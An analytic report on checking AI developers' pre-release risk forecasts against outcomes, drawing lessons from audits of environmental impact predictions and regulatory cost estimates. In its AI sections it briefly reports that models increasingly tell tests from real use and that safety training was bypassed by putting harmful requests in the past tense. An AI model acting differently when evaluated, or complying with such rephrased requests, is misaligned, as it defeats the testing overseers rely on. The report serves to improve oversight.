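# Checking AI developers' pre-release risk forecasts against what happened

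## What is forecast before release, and what a retrospective check is

When a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a document about the model's abilities, its dangers and the safeguards around it. Much of that document is prediction. If the company writes that the model rarely deceives its users, or that filters will block nearly all requests for help with a weapon, it is predicting what will happen once millions of people have the model. In this report, a forecast is any statement from before release that later events could confirm or contradict, even if its author didn't call it a forecast. A retrospective check compares the forecast with the outcome. An estimate made before the event is called *ex ante*, and one based on observation afterwards is called *ex post*.

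Such checks are new to AI. Two older fields, environmental impact assessment and regulatory impact analysis, have decades of them.

### The documents and the decisions that rest on them

The system card is the most common of the AI documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers now normally publish the results of their pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", with basic facts about how they trained the model and its possible limitations. The two terms once had different meanings. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, uses "model card" for a document about a single model and "system card" for one about the whole product, which may combine several models with other software. Developers write these cards themselves, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum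 and colleagues, 2026) calls their adoption uneven.

A frontier safety framework is a standing policy, written before the model it will apply to. It names the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection, often in the form of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have followed. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have also built on the idea. The frameworks attach different consequences to similar findings. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta's forbids release of a model with a "high" risk rating, while OpenAI's calls for safeguards at "high" and halts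 development only at "critical".

The risk report is the newest of the three documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, plus some that only its staff use, and must give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Experts inside the company draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The board and the company's oversight trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must also approve it if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

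So a release can depend on a forecast. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. In each of its risk reports, Anthropic must describe how safeguards have changed since the last report, reconsider some decisions to use new models internally, and acknowledge missed goals. These backward-looking requirements do not include comparing the last report's risk ratings with what has happened since.

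### Two older practices

*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) defines environmental impact assessment as a procedure for predicting the environmental impacts of projects before their development. The landmark law is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which called for a "detailed statement" on the environmental impact of proposals, according to the *EIA Training Resource Manual*. Usually, someone who wants to build a dam or a factory describes how it would affect water, air, wildlife and neighbours, and an authority reads the description before granting or refusing permission.

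Regulatory impact analysis does something similar for rules. An agency that wants to limit a pollutant from power stations first estimates what the limit will cost the operators and what the cleaner air will be worth. A 1981 presidential order made such an analysis compulsory for major federal rules in the United States. After the limit has been in force for some years, an economist can check what the operators actually spent. The agency is in roughly the same position as the dam builder because it wants the rule, but the firms that would pay for the rule have both the motive and the figures to dispute its estimate.

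### Prediction, compliance and procedure

"Audit" has several meanings in this literature. *Terminologies relating to EIA follow-up* (2002), a training handout with definitions from Elvis Au, uses it for checks with different aims. A prediction audit compares predicted impacts with actual ones to measure how accurate the predictions were. A compliance audit verifies that the people running the project are meeting their obligations, mainly by checking whether they carried out the measures they promised. A third kind of audit judges the systems and procedures themselves.

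*EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996) revisits six projects in Western Australia and includes an example of a prediction audit, for a seven-metre dam across a seasonal brook. Lampreys swim up the brook from the sea to spawn. The forecast was that they would get past the dam by travelling overland, and the promoters proposed to keep suitable vegetation beside it to help them. In fact, the shape of the wall and the earthworks blocked the lampreys until the managers filled cracks, smoothed sharp corners and laid a mesh to guide them round.

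A compliance audit of the same dam would have checked whether the vegetation was there. All of it could have been there while the lampreys were still stuck below the wall. Across all six projects, Morrison-Saunders counted 284 management actions and found that the operators had carried out 92% of them as planned. The operators did most of what they had promised, but this figure doesn't measure how well anyone had predicted the effects.

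A procedural audit checks whether people followed the prescribed steps, not whether their evaluations gave the right answer. Anthropic (2026) describes one on its page of policy updates. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under its own framework and found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Under the current policy, Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also provides for outside experts to criticise the reasoning of some risk reports, but it asks for their comments within 30 days of receipt, when there is hardly any outcome to compare with the forecast.

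Morrison-Saunders himself thought prediction audits were overrated. A promoter could correctly predict a string of minor, reversible effects, miss one major, irreversible effect, and still score well. He preferred to ask whether the environment ended up protected, and he found that managers often dealt with impacts that nobody had predicted well. His point about scores seems right, and it applies at least as strongly to AI, where a system card may contain dozens of correct statements about harmless matters and one that matters. His preference for outcomes over accuracy is harder to apply to AI. Managers can repair a dam wall after the lampreys have failed to climb it, but some of the harms in a risk report would leave no chance to correct the mistake, so for those harms the decision to release depends on the forecast itself.

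### Error, bias and misrepresentation

A forecast of how a model will behave can be badly wrong even when no one is at fault. The main reason is that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, which Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Some tests fail to measure what they are meant to measure, for instance because multiple-choice questions let a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Some harms also appear only in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to err, for example by endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything, and researchers have gotten past safety training by putting a harmful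 request in the past tense.

Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, so a forecast of its abilities may be too high, while a forecast of its harms based on the same tests may be too low. OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap between testing and real use with deployment simulation, in which it replays past users' conversations using an unreleased model.

All of these errors are honest. Bias is error that runs consistently in one direction across many forecasts. It can also be honest, since a team that has worked on a model for a year may think well of it. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberate distortion to win approval.

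An auditor can't tell from one bad miss why the forecast was wrong. Another of the Western Australian projects, a mineral sands processing plant, had odour problems soon after its first stage was complete because the pollution-control equipment worked much less well than expected. Morrison-Saunders treats this as a surprise, and it may well have been one. But the odours would have been the same if the company's engineers always trusted suppliers' figures too much, or if somebody had known that the equipment was weak and kept quiet until the permit was granted.

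A single miss is weak evidence that a forecaster is biased. In an invented example, an unbiased forecaster predicts how many harmful replies a model will give per 100,000 conversation turns. The forecast is typically off by a factor of two (the errors are log-normal, with a standard deviation of one doubling). About one outcome in six will then be at least double the forecast. For a biased forecaster with the same scatter, who typically predicts half the true rate, about one outcome in two will be. A single miss of that size therefore favours bias by about three to one, which is not much if most forecasters are unbiased. Ten forecasts provide much stronger evidence. At least nine of the ten outcomes will exceed the forecast about one time in a hundred for the unbiased forecaster, and about half the time for the biased one. This assumes that the errors are independent. Forecasts from one company,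 using one set of tests, probably share errors, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts would.

Even a long run of misses in one direction cannot show whether forecasters were biased or misrepresented what they expected. To tell which, an auditor needs evidence of what they knew at the time, such as internal drafts, test results they left out, or a private estimate that differs from the public one. System cards seldom help. NTIA complained in 2024 that their lack of a common format made it difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Its examples included Meta, whose card for the model LLaMA broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one web collection. The card for LLaMA 2 described the data only as a new mix from public sources and did not explain why it gave less detail.

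### How far the comparison carries

The strongest reason to learn from dams and regulations is that the party that wants approval usually supplies the forecast. In AI, forecasting and approval can be even less separate. An environmental authority is independent of the company that wants to build, but under Anthropic's policy the same two officers approve the risk report and decide on release.

The other reason is that few people go back to check. *Implementation and follow up* (2002), a chapter of the United Nations training manual, calls follow-up "critically important but relatively neglected" and warns that without it an assessment becomes "a paper exercise to secure an approval". Dipper found that post-auditing was not widespread. Those who do go back often find predictions they cannot test. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions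 from 28 British projects and found that 377 could not be audited because they were too vague or lacked the necessary data. For AI, Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks remain limited, with little public information and no standard external audit. Checking whether the companies' forecasts came true would be a further step beyond those assessments.

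The comparison weakens once the model is released, because an AI developer can retrain it or adjust its filters while people are using it. The model that the forecast described then no longer exists in quite the same form. Projects change too, and the *EIA Training Resource Manual* lists changes to design and mitigation among the common difficulties of an audit, but the dam's managers altered a wall and then watched the lampreys. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One clarified the threshold for AI that automates AI research, and another revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anyone checking a statement from March that a model falls below a threshold has to use the threshold as it stood in March.

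Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could cause the tests behind a forecast to miss a dangerous ability. I know of nothing like this in the environmental literature, where a river, for example, does not behave differently because somebody is measuring it.

The effects of a model are harder to locate than those of a dam, which lie mostly along one river. A model goes into products in many countries, and the harm may occur far from the developer or the regulator. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, anyone can download the model and use it where no one is monitoring. Some harms will have no forecast to check, because most organisations, according to Ziosi and colleagues, do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

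Forecasts of rare catastrophes are the hardest to check. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. If the yearly chance of such an event is one in a thousand, the probability of a year without one is 99.9%. If the chance is ten times higher, that probability is still 99%. A year without such an event therefore barely helps an auditor tell which estimate was right, and several such years help only a little more. An auditor can learn more by checking the smaller forecasts that the risk rating depends on, such as how often a filter lets a dangerous request through.

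## How accurate environmental impact predictions turned out to be

Environmental auditors have spent decades checking small-scale forecasts, such as whether lampreys will get past a dam. In a British audit of 28 projects, nearly half of the predictions were impossible to check, and about four in five of the rest proved right or nearly right. Auditors elsewhere defined "right" differently. Wind farm forecasts did much worse when researchers compared them with counts of dead birds under the turbines.

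### Two percentages from one British audit

Christopher Wood, Ben Dipper and Carys Jones published the British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, in 2000. They visited sites, interviewed people and read documents to find out how the 865 predictions had turned out. All the projects had received planning permission.

| Result | Predictions | Share of the auditable | Share of all |
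|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 79% | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 21% | 12% |
| Not auditable | 377 | – | 44% |
| Total | 865 | 488 predictions | 865 predictions |

The 79% is the success rate of predictions that were open to a test. It would interest an engineer who wants to know how well the usual methods work when they produce a definite answer. The 44% is closer to the concern of the official who read a whole statement before granting permission, because it is the share of the predictions that anyone could later confirm. As a measure of accuracy it is too harsh, since it treats an untestable prediction in the same way as a false one. (The 44% that nobody could audit are different predictions from the 44% that proved accurate. The two figures match by coincidence.)

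The share of all 865 predictions that came true is unknown, because 377 of them could not be audited. It is 44% if all of those were false, 66% if half were true, and 88% if all were true. Quoting 79%, the rate among the auditable predictions, as the accuracy of British environmental statements assumes that the unauditable ones came true just as often.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a developer announces that nine of its ten checkable forecasts about a model came true, but the system card contained another 90 that nobody could check. The success rate across all 100 forecasts could be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

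Both percentages also leave out harms that nobody predicted. The British auditors found only six of those. In his study of six Western Australian projects, Morrison-Saunders also listed 75 impacts that had occurred and looked for each one in the original documents. The forecasters had predicted 57% of them accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining 14%, ten or eleven impacts, were unexpected. So his six projects produced more surprises than the 28 British ones. His projects may have been riskier, or he may have defined impacts more broadly. He may also have had better records, since a surprise is counted only if somebody notices it.

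### What auditors counted as accurate

The main American audit, from 1987, followed up 239 impacts that agencies had forecast in 29 environmental impact statements, chosen as a representative cross-section. It found relatively few inaccurate forecasts and even fewer unanticipated impacts, much like the British result. However, only 30% of the outcomes were close to the forecast without qualification. Almost as many forecasts were rated accurate mainly because they were so vague that the outcome could hardly contradict them.

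Wood, Dipper and Jones classed vague predictions as unauditable, so the British and American figures are not comparable. If the vague American forecasts are counted as accurate, nearly 60% of the 239 were accurate. If they are excluded, as Wood, Dipper and Jones would have done, a little over 40% of the remaining forecasts were close.

An Australian audit by R. C. Buckley, published in 1991, reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, which takes the figure from the ecologist Joanne Treweek. This figure may not be comparable with the British 79%, because "50% accurate" can mean either that half of the predictions came true or that the typical forecast was half, or double, the actual figure. If a company forecasts 50 tonnes of dust a year and the plant emits 100, the forecast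 is 50% accurate in the second sense, yet an auditor with a generous tolerance might call it nearly accurate.

An audit can avoid this ambiguity by measuring how far off each prediction was instead of sorting predictions into right and wrong. *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* describes an audit of three cases that measured the gap between the predicted and monitored impact at each site. Those gaps show the size and direction of the errors, which a pass rate does not. With only a pass rate, a reader who suspects the forecaster of optimism cannot tell whether most of the failures were harms that proved worse than predicted.

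*A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) compared the impact statement for Olympic Dam, a mine in South Australia, with ten years of wildlife monitoring. The statement had confirmed or predicted the presence of over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species that observers later recorded. This is a good result, though a company could score 100% by listing every species in the region. The score also covers only which species lived around the mine, and that is easier to predict than how the mine would affect them.

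Predicting that nothing will happen can also produce a high accuracy score, but a correct prediction of no impact gives little information about the impacts that did occur. In *Environmental auditing*, Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992) examined artificial waterways in Western Australia and found the accuracy of the predictions encouraging, as far as they could check it. But Morrison-Saunders reports that they also concluded that accuracy was a poor guide to what had happened to the environment.

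Of the 340 predictions that Morrison-Saunders studied across six projects, 38% matched some actual impact, 44% did not, and he had no information on the other 18%. Someone who always predicted "no impact" would have been right for 54% of the predictions with a known result. A simple rule like this is called a baseline forecast, and a forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing. A 79% success rate is impressive if the baseline would have scored 50% on the same predictions, but not if it would have scored 80%.

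Even then, a forecast of harm may fail to come true because people acted on it. In about a third of the cases where no impact followed, managers had taken some step that prevented it. For example, the owners of the mineral sands plant with the odour problem proposed a second stage two years after the first. It would double the capacity, but they predicted that better pollution control would reduce total emissions. On the whole, the new plant caused no odour problems. An auditor would be wrong to count a warning about odour as a mistake just because no odour was found at the site.

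### Why so many predictions could not be checked

Besides vague wording and missing data, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* gives a third main reason, time dependency.

Some predictions can't be checked because the forecaster worded them vaguely. In another British count, 78% of 366 predictions from eight projects were in words rather than numbers. Predictions in words can be testable. The lamprey forecast contained no number, and it plainly failed. But a phrase like "some disturbance to nesting birds may occur" is compatible with one abandoned nest or a hundred. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, acknowledges that statements about impacts are often vague and unverifiable. It adds that reports tend to leave out how uncertain the predictions are, perhaps because practitioners want to look confident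 and avoid a challenge. Both habits protect the author, because nobody can show that a vague statement is wrong and few readers will question a confident one.

When auditors lack the data to check a forecast, it is usually because someone else didn't collect it. Checking a forecast that a stream will lose a tenth of its fish requires a fish count before construction and another afterwards, but once the developer has the permit, it has little reason to pay for the second. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, wrote that scientists who assess aquatic life usually have to predict impacts without testing their predictions. Bailey and colleagues couldn't follow up many of the predictions for the waterways they studied because monitoring data was lacking. Treweek thought the lack of monitoring had also "greatly hampered the development of predictive methods", because people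 cannot improve their forecasts if they never learn how they turned out.

Sometimes the forecast is clear and the data exist, but the project has changed. *Systematic review of onshore wind farm collisions*, from ARI, a research institute of the government of Victoria, Australia, notes that the number, model and position of turbines often change during planning and approval. If a company forecasts the bird deaths from thirty small turbines and then builds twelve large ones, the auditor can either discard the forecast or judge it against a different wind farm from the one it was made for.

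Time dependency is the least obvious obstacle to checking predictions. If a quarry company promises that new trees will hide the site "in the long term", an auditor who sees bare rock after five years can't conclude that the prediction was wrong, because it gave no date. An auditor who waits thirty years may find that the company and its records are gone. Some predictions do give a date but still can't be tested because the audit comes too early.

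### Whether the checkable predictions are a fair sample

The predictions that could be checked probably aren't representative, but it is hard to tell whether they were more or less accurate than the rest. Regulators tend to require measurements where the law sets a limit, such as on noise or discharges. Engineers have established models for predicting these, and operators who see a reading rise can cut back before it exceeds the limit. If most of the checkable predictions are of this kind, the 79% overstates how accurate the rest were.

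The Olympic Dam results suggest that outcomes that are hard to measure may also be hard to predict. Read found the impact statement's predictions less accurate for mammals than for other animals, because the mammal populations were sparse and prone to sudden surges. Such populations are also hard to count, so auditors with a tight budget might check the predictions about birds, skip those about mammals, and overestimate the statement's accuracy.

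Vague predictions, however, are often true. "Some disturbance may occur" is true of almost any building site. If most of the 377 unauditable British predictions were this vague, the share of true predictions could well be higher than 79%, although the vague ones would have been of little use.

Projects are also filtered before any predictions are selected, because auditors can only visit those that were built. They never learn whether the forecasts for rejected projects were right. This matters little if officials approve nearly every project, but a lot if they reject those with the worst predicted impacts, as they did with the wind farms in southern Spain.

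### Predicted and recorded bird deaths at wind farms

Very few researchers have compared bird carcass counts at wind farms with the forecasts made before construction, although wind farms should be a good place to test forecasts. A dead bird is easy to define, and many regulators require somebody to look for carcasses. *Summary of Bird Fatality Monitoring Data Contained in AWWIC* draws on 331 monitoring studies at 254 wind projects in the United States alone.

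One exception comes from Tarifa, on the Strait of Gibraltar, where large numbers of storks and birds of prey pass on migration. Ferrer, de Lucas and colleagues, in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, started with 53 sites that developers had proposed. In 1999 and 2000, observers spent more than 7,000 hours there counting the birds that flew over. The planning authorities combined the counts with other information, such as the distance to nests and the share of endangered species, and gave each site a risk level from 1 to 3. They licensed 20 sites, most of them at level 1. Once the turbines were running, trained observers searched under every turbine for dead birds each day.

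The observers found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures. The overall death rate, 1.33 birds per turbine per year, was one of the highest on record. The forecasts did not help identify which farms would kill the most birds. The number of birds seen per hour before construction explained 0.04% of the variation in deaths, and neither of the two risk indexes used to set the risk levels was significantly related to mortality. Forecasts for a single species did slightly better. Farms with more vultures overhead tended to kill more vultures, with a correlation of 0.44, on the edge of statistical significance.

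The likely explanation is that the assessors measured at the wrong scale. Soaring birds follow air currents, which depend on the terrain, so a turbine in the wrong spot can be dangerous even where few birds pass. Deaths of birds of prey varied about twice as much between turbines on the same farm as between farms. The assessors could not have allowed for this, because the developers had not yet decided where each turbine would stand.

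The Spanish result is weaker than it looks, however, because the authorities had already rejected the sites with the most birds. Bird counts at the 20 approved sites varied only about a third as much as the counts at all 53. If the correlation between counts and deaths would have been 0.5 with farms on every site, then under standard assumptions it would shrink to about 0.2 among the approved ones, and 20 farms are too few to distinguish 0.2 from zero. Ferrer and colleagues respond that the approved and rejected sites overlapped a good deal in their numbers of vultures and kestrels, and that too many birds died at the approved sites for a method meant to admit only low-impact farms. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on guesses about farms that were never built. AI auditors will have the same problem, because there is no record of harm in public use for a model that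 its developer judged too dangerous to release.

According to Reuters Events' *Avian mortality*, wind developers in the province of Cádiz funded the study because they were worried about bird deaths at projects that had passed their assessments. Reuters Events also pointed out that the findings could lead to more permits. A developer whose site had failed on its bird count would benefit from a finding that bird counts predict very little. This conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing the data, but it makes a second study from somewhere else desirable.

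Japanese wind farm assessments forecast the number of birds that turbines will kill. The usual models multiply how often birds enter the area swept by the blades, the chance that a blade hits a bird passing through, the share of time the turbine is running, and the share of birds that fail to steer clear. Shimada and Matsuda, in *Validation of Japanese Collision Risk Models Using Post-Construction Carcass Survey Data*, compared such forecasts with several years of carcass searches at two wind farms, allowing for carcasses that searchers miss or scavengers remove. If the forecasts were sound, about 95% of them should have fallen within the range that the carcasses implied. Five out of eight did for one model, and ten out of fourteen for the other. All seven misses were underestimates, and overall the searchers found about 5.4 times as many carcasses as the forecasts implied.

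All seven forecasts were too low, but the small numbers involved make this weaker evidence of bias. Even when searchers find no carcasses, the data are compatible with about three deaths, so a survey could show that a forecast of one or two deaths was too low but not that it was too high. The factor of 5.4 is better evidence of a real tendency to underestimate, although it comes from just two sites. A single assumption could account for all of it. These models assume by default that 98% of birds avoid the turbine, a figure that assessors normally take from official guidance without measuring it at the site. If 89% avoided it, there would be 5.4 times as many deaths. Shimada and Matsuda regard this as a plausible source of the error but warn that other parts of the model may contribute.

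The carcass counts are themselves estimates. *Estimating mortality of small passerine birds colliding with wind turbines* points out that searches follow no common standard, that some last only a few weeks, and that most fail to find small songbirds. According to ARI, most of the older turbines in Victoria are no longer monitored for collisions. If searchers miss most of the dead songbirds, a forecast that was far too low can look accurate.

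Forecasters sometimes overestimate harm, too. In 2009, a group of conservation biologists who were not promoting a wind farm simulated Spain's Egyptian vulture population, including deaths at turbines. *How Accurate Are Population Predictions?* (Ferrer, García-Macía and colleagues, 2025) compared their forecast with the actual population. The simulation predicted a fall from 1,529 breeding pairs in 2008 to none in 2021, but there were 1,612 pairs in 2021.

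Ferrer and colleagues partly credit people who protected the vultures. In Andalusia, the authorities cut known poisoning cases from 205 in 2006 to 21 in 2019, conservationists put out food for some breeding pairs, and wind farm staff stopped turbines when large birds came near. But Andalusia had only 33 of the 1,529 pairs, so these efforts can't explain much of the national error. The method probably caused more of it. The 2009 group based its prediction on four years of data and five dead vultures, all from Andalusia, and assumed that every pair in Spain within 15 kilometres of a wind farm ran the same risk.

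The forecast for Andalusia itself is harder to judge. The simulation predicted that the local vultures would die out too, but 28 of the 33 pairs were still there in 2021. Ferrer and colleagues think the 2009 warning was important because it encouraged people to protect the birds. An auditor who compared only the predicted zero pairs with the actual 28 would call the warning a failure, and would reach the same conclusion if nobody had protected the vultures and they had survived anyway.

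## How accurate estimates of regulatory costs and benefits turned out to be

Economists who review past regulations usually find that the agency overestimated what the rules would cost in total. The agency often overestimated the benefits too, because the rules were only partly carried out. But US federal agencies overestimated the cost of removing each ton of pollution about as often as they underestimated it. These findings come from a few dozen rules that were not chosen at random.

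Even an estimate in dollars, which looks easier to check than a forecast that "some disturbance may occur", can't be checked against an observed cost. The cost of a rule is the difference between what firms spent and what they would have spent without it, and nobody can observe the second figure. A power company's invoices show what it paid for a filter, but not whether it would have bought the filter anyway. So the *ex post* figure is also an estimate, though a better informed one.

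### Total cost and cost per unit

The best-known audit is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), by economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The economists searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both a cost estimate made beforehand by a competent agency and a fairly detailed study of the cost made afterwards, usually by an academic or another independent analyst. Some experts were sure that good evidence existed for a particular rule, but the economists couldn't find it. They ended up with 25 rules. Ten came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the workplace safety agency OSHA, four from California and three from other countries.

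An estimate counted as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's error range or within 25% of its single best guess. The studies differed too much for a more exact measure, so the result is a count of rules rather than an average error.

| What the agency estimated | Too high | About right | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
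| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the working paper's abstract, six rules had a higher total cost than expected, but that is the figure for unit cost. The paper's main text and table both give two for total cost. In the journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), which covers 28 rules, total cost was overestimated for 14 and underestimated for three.

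For the 18 federal rules, unit cost estimates were too high six times, too low six times and about right six times. Almost all of the tendency to overestimate in the middle row of the table comes from the California and foreign rules, where six of the seven estimates were too high.

A federal agency can get a rule's unit cost right and its total cost wrong if it misjudges how much pollution the rule will remove. Harrington and colleagues use the example of a hundred plants that each emit 100 units of pollution a day. A rule requires each plant to cut its emissions to 25 units, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The agency would forecast a total cost of $20 million for a cut of 7,500 units, or about $2,667 per unit. If only 60 plants comply, they spend $12 million and cut 4,500 units. The forecasts of total cost and pollution reduction were both two-thirds too high, but the forecast cost per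 unit was exactly right. Someone who looked only at total cost would think the rule had achieved its goal for less money than forecast.

The industry spent far less on complying with OSHA's 1970s standard for coke ovens than OSHA had forecast, mainly because many firms didn't fully comply. They may have held back because each unit of protection cost more than forecast. An agency can therefore overestimate the total cost of a rule even when it underestimates the unit cost.

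The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major rules, reached the opposite conclusion about the same estimate. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), OMB counted the cost of the coke-oven standard as underestimated because the engineering controls it required turned out not to be feasible. OMB also disagreed with Harrington and colleagues about a ban on dinoseb, a pesticide used on peanuts. EPA had predicted a loss of about $70 million in the first year, but it then let farmers use another chemical, paraquat, and they saved around $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues counted the total cost as overestimated, but OMB counted it as underestimated, partly because nobody had measured how much of the crop farmers lost by switching to the weaker chemical.

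Harrington and colleagues compared the coke oven forecast with what firms spent, while OMB compared it with what the rule would have cost if firms had complied. Neither made a mistake. I find OMB's comparison more useful for judging the forecaster and the other more useful for judging the burden on industry, but an auditor who doesn't choose between them in advance can get either answer.

### Why the estimates missed

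Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, were more interested in why cost estimates were wrong than in whether they were too high or too low. They gathered 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and found that firms had complied with ten of the rules differently than EPA expected. The most common cause of error was a wrong baseline, the estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which affected eight rules. The second most common was innovation that EPA had not properly considered, which affected six.

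EPA's cost forecast for the US programme to cut sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, contained several large errors that happened to cancel. Analysts failed to foresee about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, largely because deregulated railways began to carry more low-sulphur coal to the East. They also expected scrubbers, which clean a power station's exhaust, to remove 80 to 85% of the sulphur dioxide, but the typical figure was around 95%. Firms traded fewer pollution permits with each other than expected, which raised compliance costs and offset some of the savings. The total cost in the first years therefore fell within EPA's range, and an auditor who checked only that total would have missed the errors.

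Most people attribute overestimates of regulatory costs to innovation, and there are good examples. When analysts first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody could produce the substitute HFC-134a commercially. Five years later, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners. Sometimes the innovation was hardly technical. Before one limit on a chemical residue in cattle took effect, officials expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers changed their practices and only three cows died.

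Agencies can also be badly wrong when they count on innovation. EPA's 2010 rule on renewable fuels assumed that producers would soon make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They didn't, so compliance cost more. EPA's analysis of its limit on arsenic in drinking water, by contrast, left out the iron-based filters that engineers were already testing and that many water systems later used. US law often requires an agency to show that firms can meet a standard with existing technology, and the agency then bases its cost estimate on that technology. Firms can use something cheaper, so the estimate is closer to a maximum than to a best guess.

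Innovation alone can't explain why regulation costs so much less than expected, because it should also make railways and weapons cheaper than expected, and those are famous for costing more. Harrington and colleagues, who raise this puzzle, offer a partial explanation. An agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, so neither gains by drawing attention to a low estimate. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's public works, is said to have understated costs on purpose to get approval, then asked for more money once construction was under way. A firm facing a new rule, however, has good reason to complain if the agency underestimates its costs, while nobody has much reason to complain about an overestimate. Underestimates therefore get corrected before publication and overestimates stay in, so the published figures tend to be too high even if the analysts' first drafts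 were not.

An AI developer's forecasts of harm could easily be biased in the opposite direction, toward understating the harm. The developer will notice if a draft system card makes its model look more dangerous than it is, but outsiders seldom have the data to correct one that makes the model look safer than it is.

Many of the cost figures come from the regulated industry. EPA often gets them from trade associations, or from contractors who hire former industry employees. These sources may exaggerate to weaken the rule, but their estimates can be too high even if they don't. A firm asked for an estimate before it knows whether a rule will pass may just quote the price of equipment it could buy tomorrow, even though it will look for a cheaper method when it has to pay.

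Finally, the rule may change after the analysts have finished. Agencies tend to propose something strict and soften it when firms object, sometimes days before the final version comes out. Harrington and colleagues suspect that cost estimates omit many of these late changes, although their evidence is anecdotal. Rules can also be scaled back later. EPA estimated the cost of a vehicle inspection programme covering 56 million vehicles across the country, but by 1999 only four states had implemented it. The total cost estimate was therefore for a programme that didn't exist as planned. Estimates of bird deaths at wind farms had a similar problem when the farms were redesigned before construction.

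Fraas and colleagues did not investigate whether EPA staff had deliberately skewed their estimates. They say such explanations could not be tested with the studies they had.

### Why an average ratio above one does not prove bias

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reports that European studies have also found more overestimates than underestimates. A British team judged the estimates too high for five of eight rules, too low for two and about right for one. For four of five European Union directives, the forecast was at least double the actual cost. Dutch forecasts from 1989 were more accurate. Five of eight were too high, but only one was at least double the actual cost, and their total of slightly over €12 billion was 13% above the actual total. According to the European Union study, the Dutch forecasts were more accurate because Dutch statistics were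 unusually good.

Simpson, an economist at EPA, accepts these counts but denies that they show bias. Such studies are often summarized by the average ratio of forecast to actual cost, which can suggest overestimation even when an agency errs equally in both directions. Suppose an agency's forecasts are double the actual cost as often as they are half of it. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the agency appears to overestimate costs by 25%. Dividing actual cost by forecast instead gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, but now the agency appears to underestimate.

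An overestimate can raise the ratio of forecast to actual cost without limit, while an underestimate can only lower it towards zero. In Simpson's example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts the mean, 100. The possible ratios are 2 (100/50) and two-thirds (100/150), so the average ratio is one and a third even though the forecast equals the mean. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes the problem in the earlier example, where the result corresponds to a ratio of exactly 1.

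Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor may not cancel out in dollars. If two rules each cost $100 million and the agency forecasts $200 million and $50 million, it has overstated the total cost by $50 million. If it forecasts $100 million for each and they cost $200 million and $50 million, it has understated the total by the same amount. The average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.25 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the agency overstated or understated the total.

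Simpson has a separate objection to counting overestimates. Costs are probably skewed, with many fairly cheap rules and a few extremely expensive ones, partly because total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the number of units, and it becomes very large only when both are large. If each of the two is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, about 60% of the products fall below the mean. An agency that always forecast the mean would be unbiased, yet its forecasts would be too high about 60% of the time.

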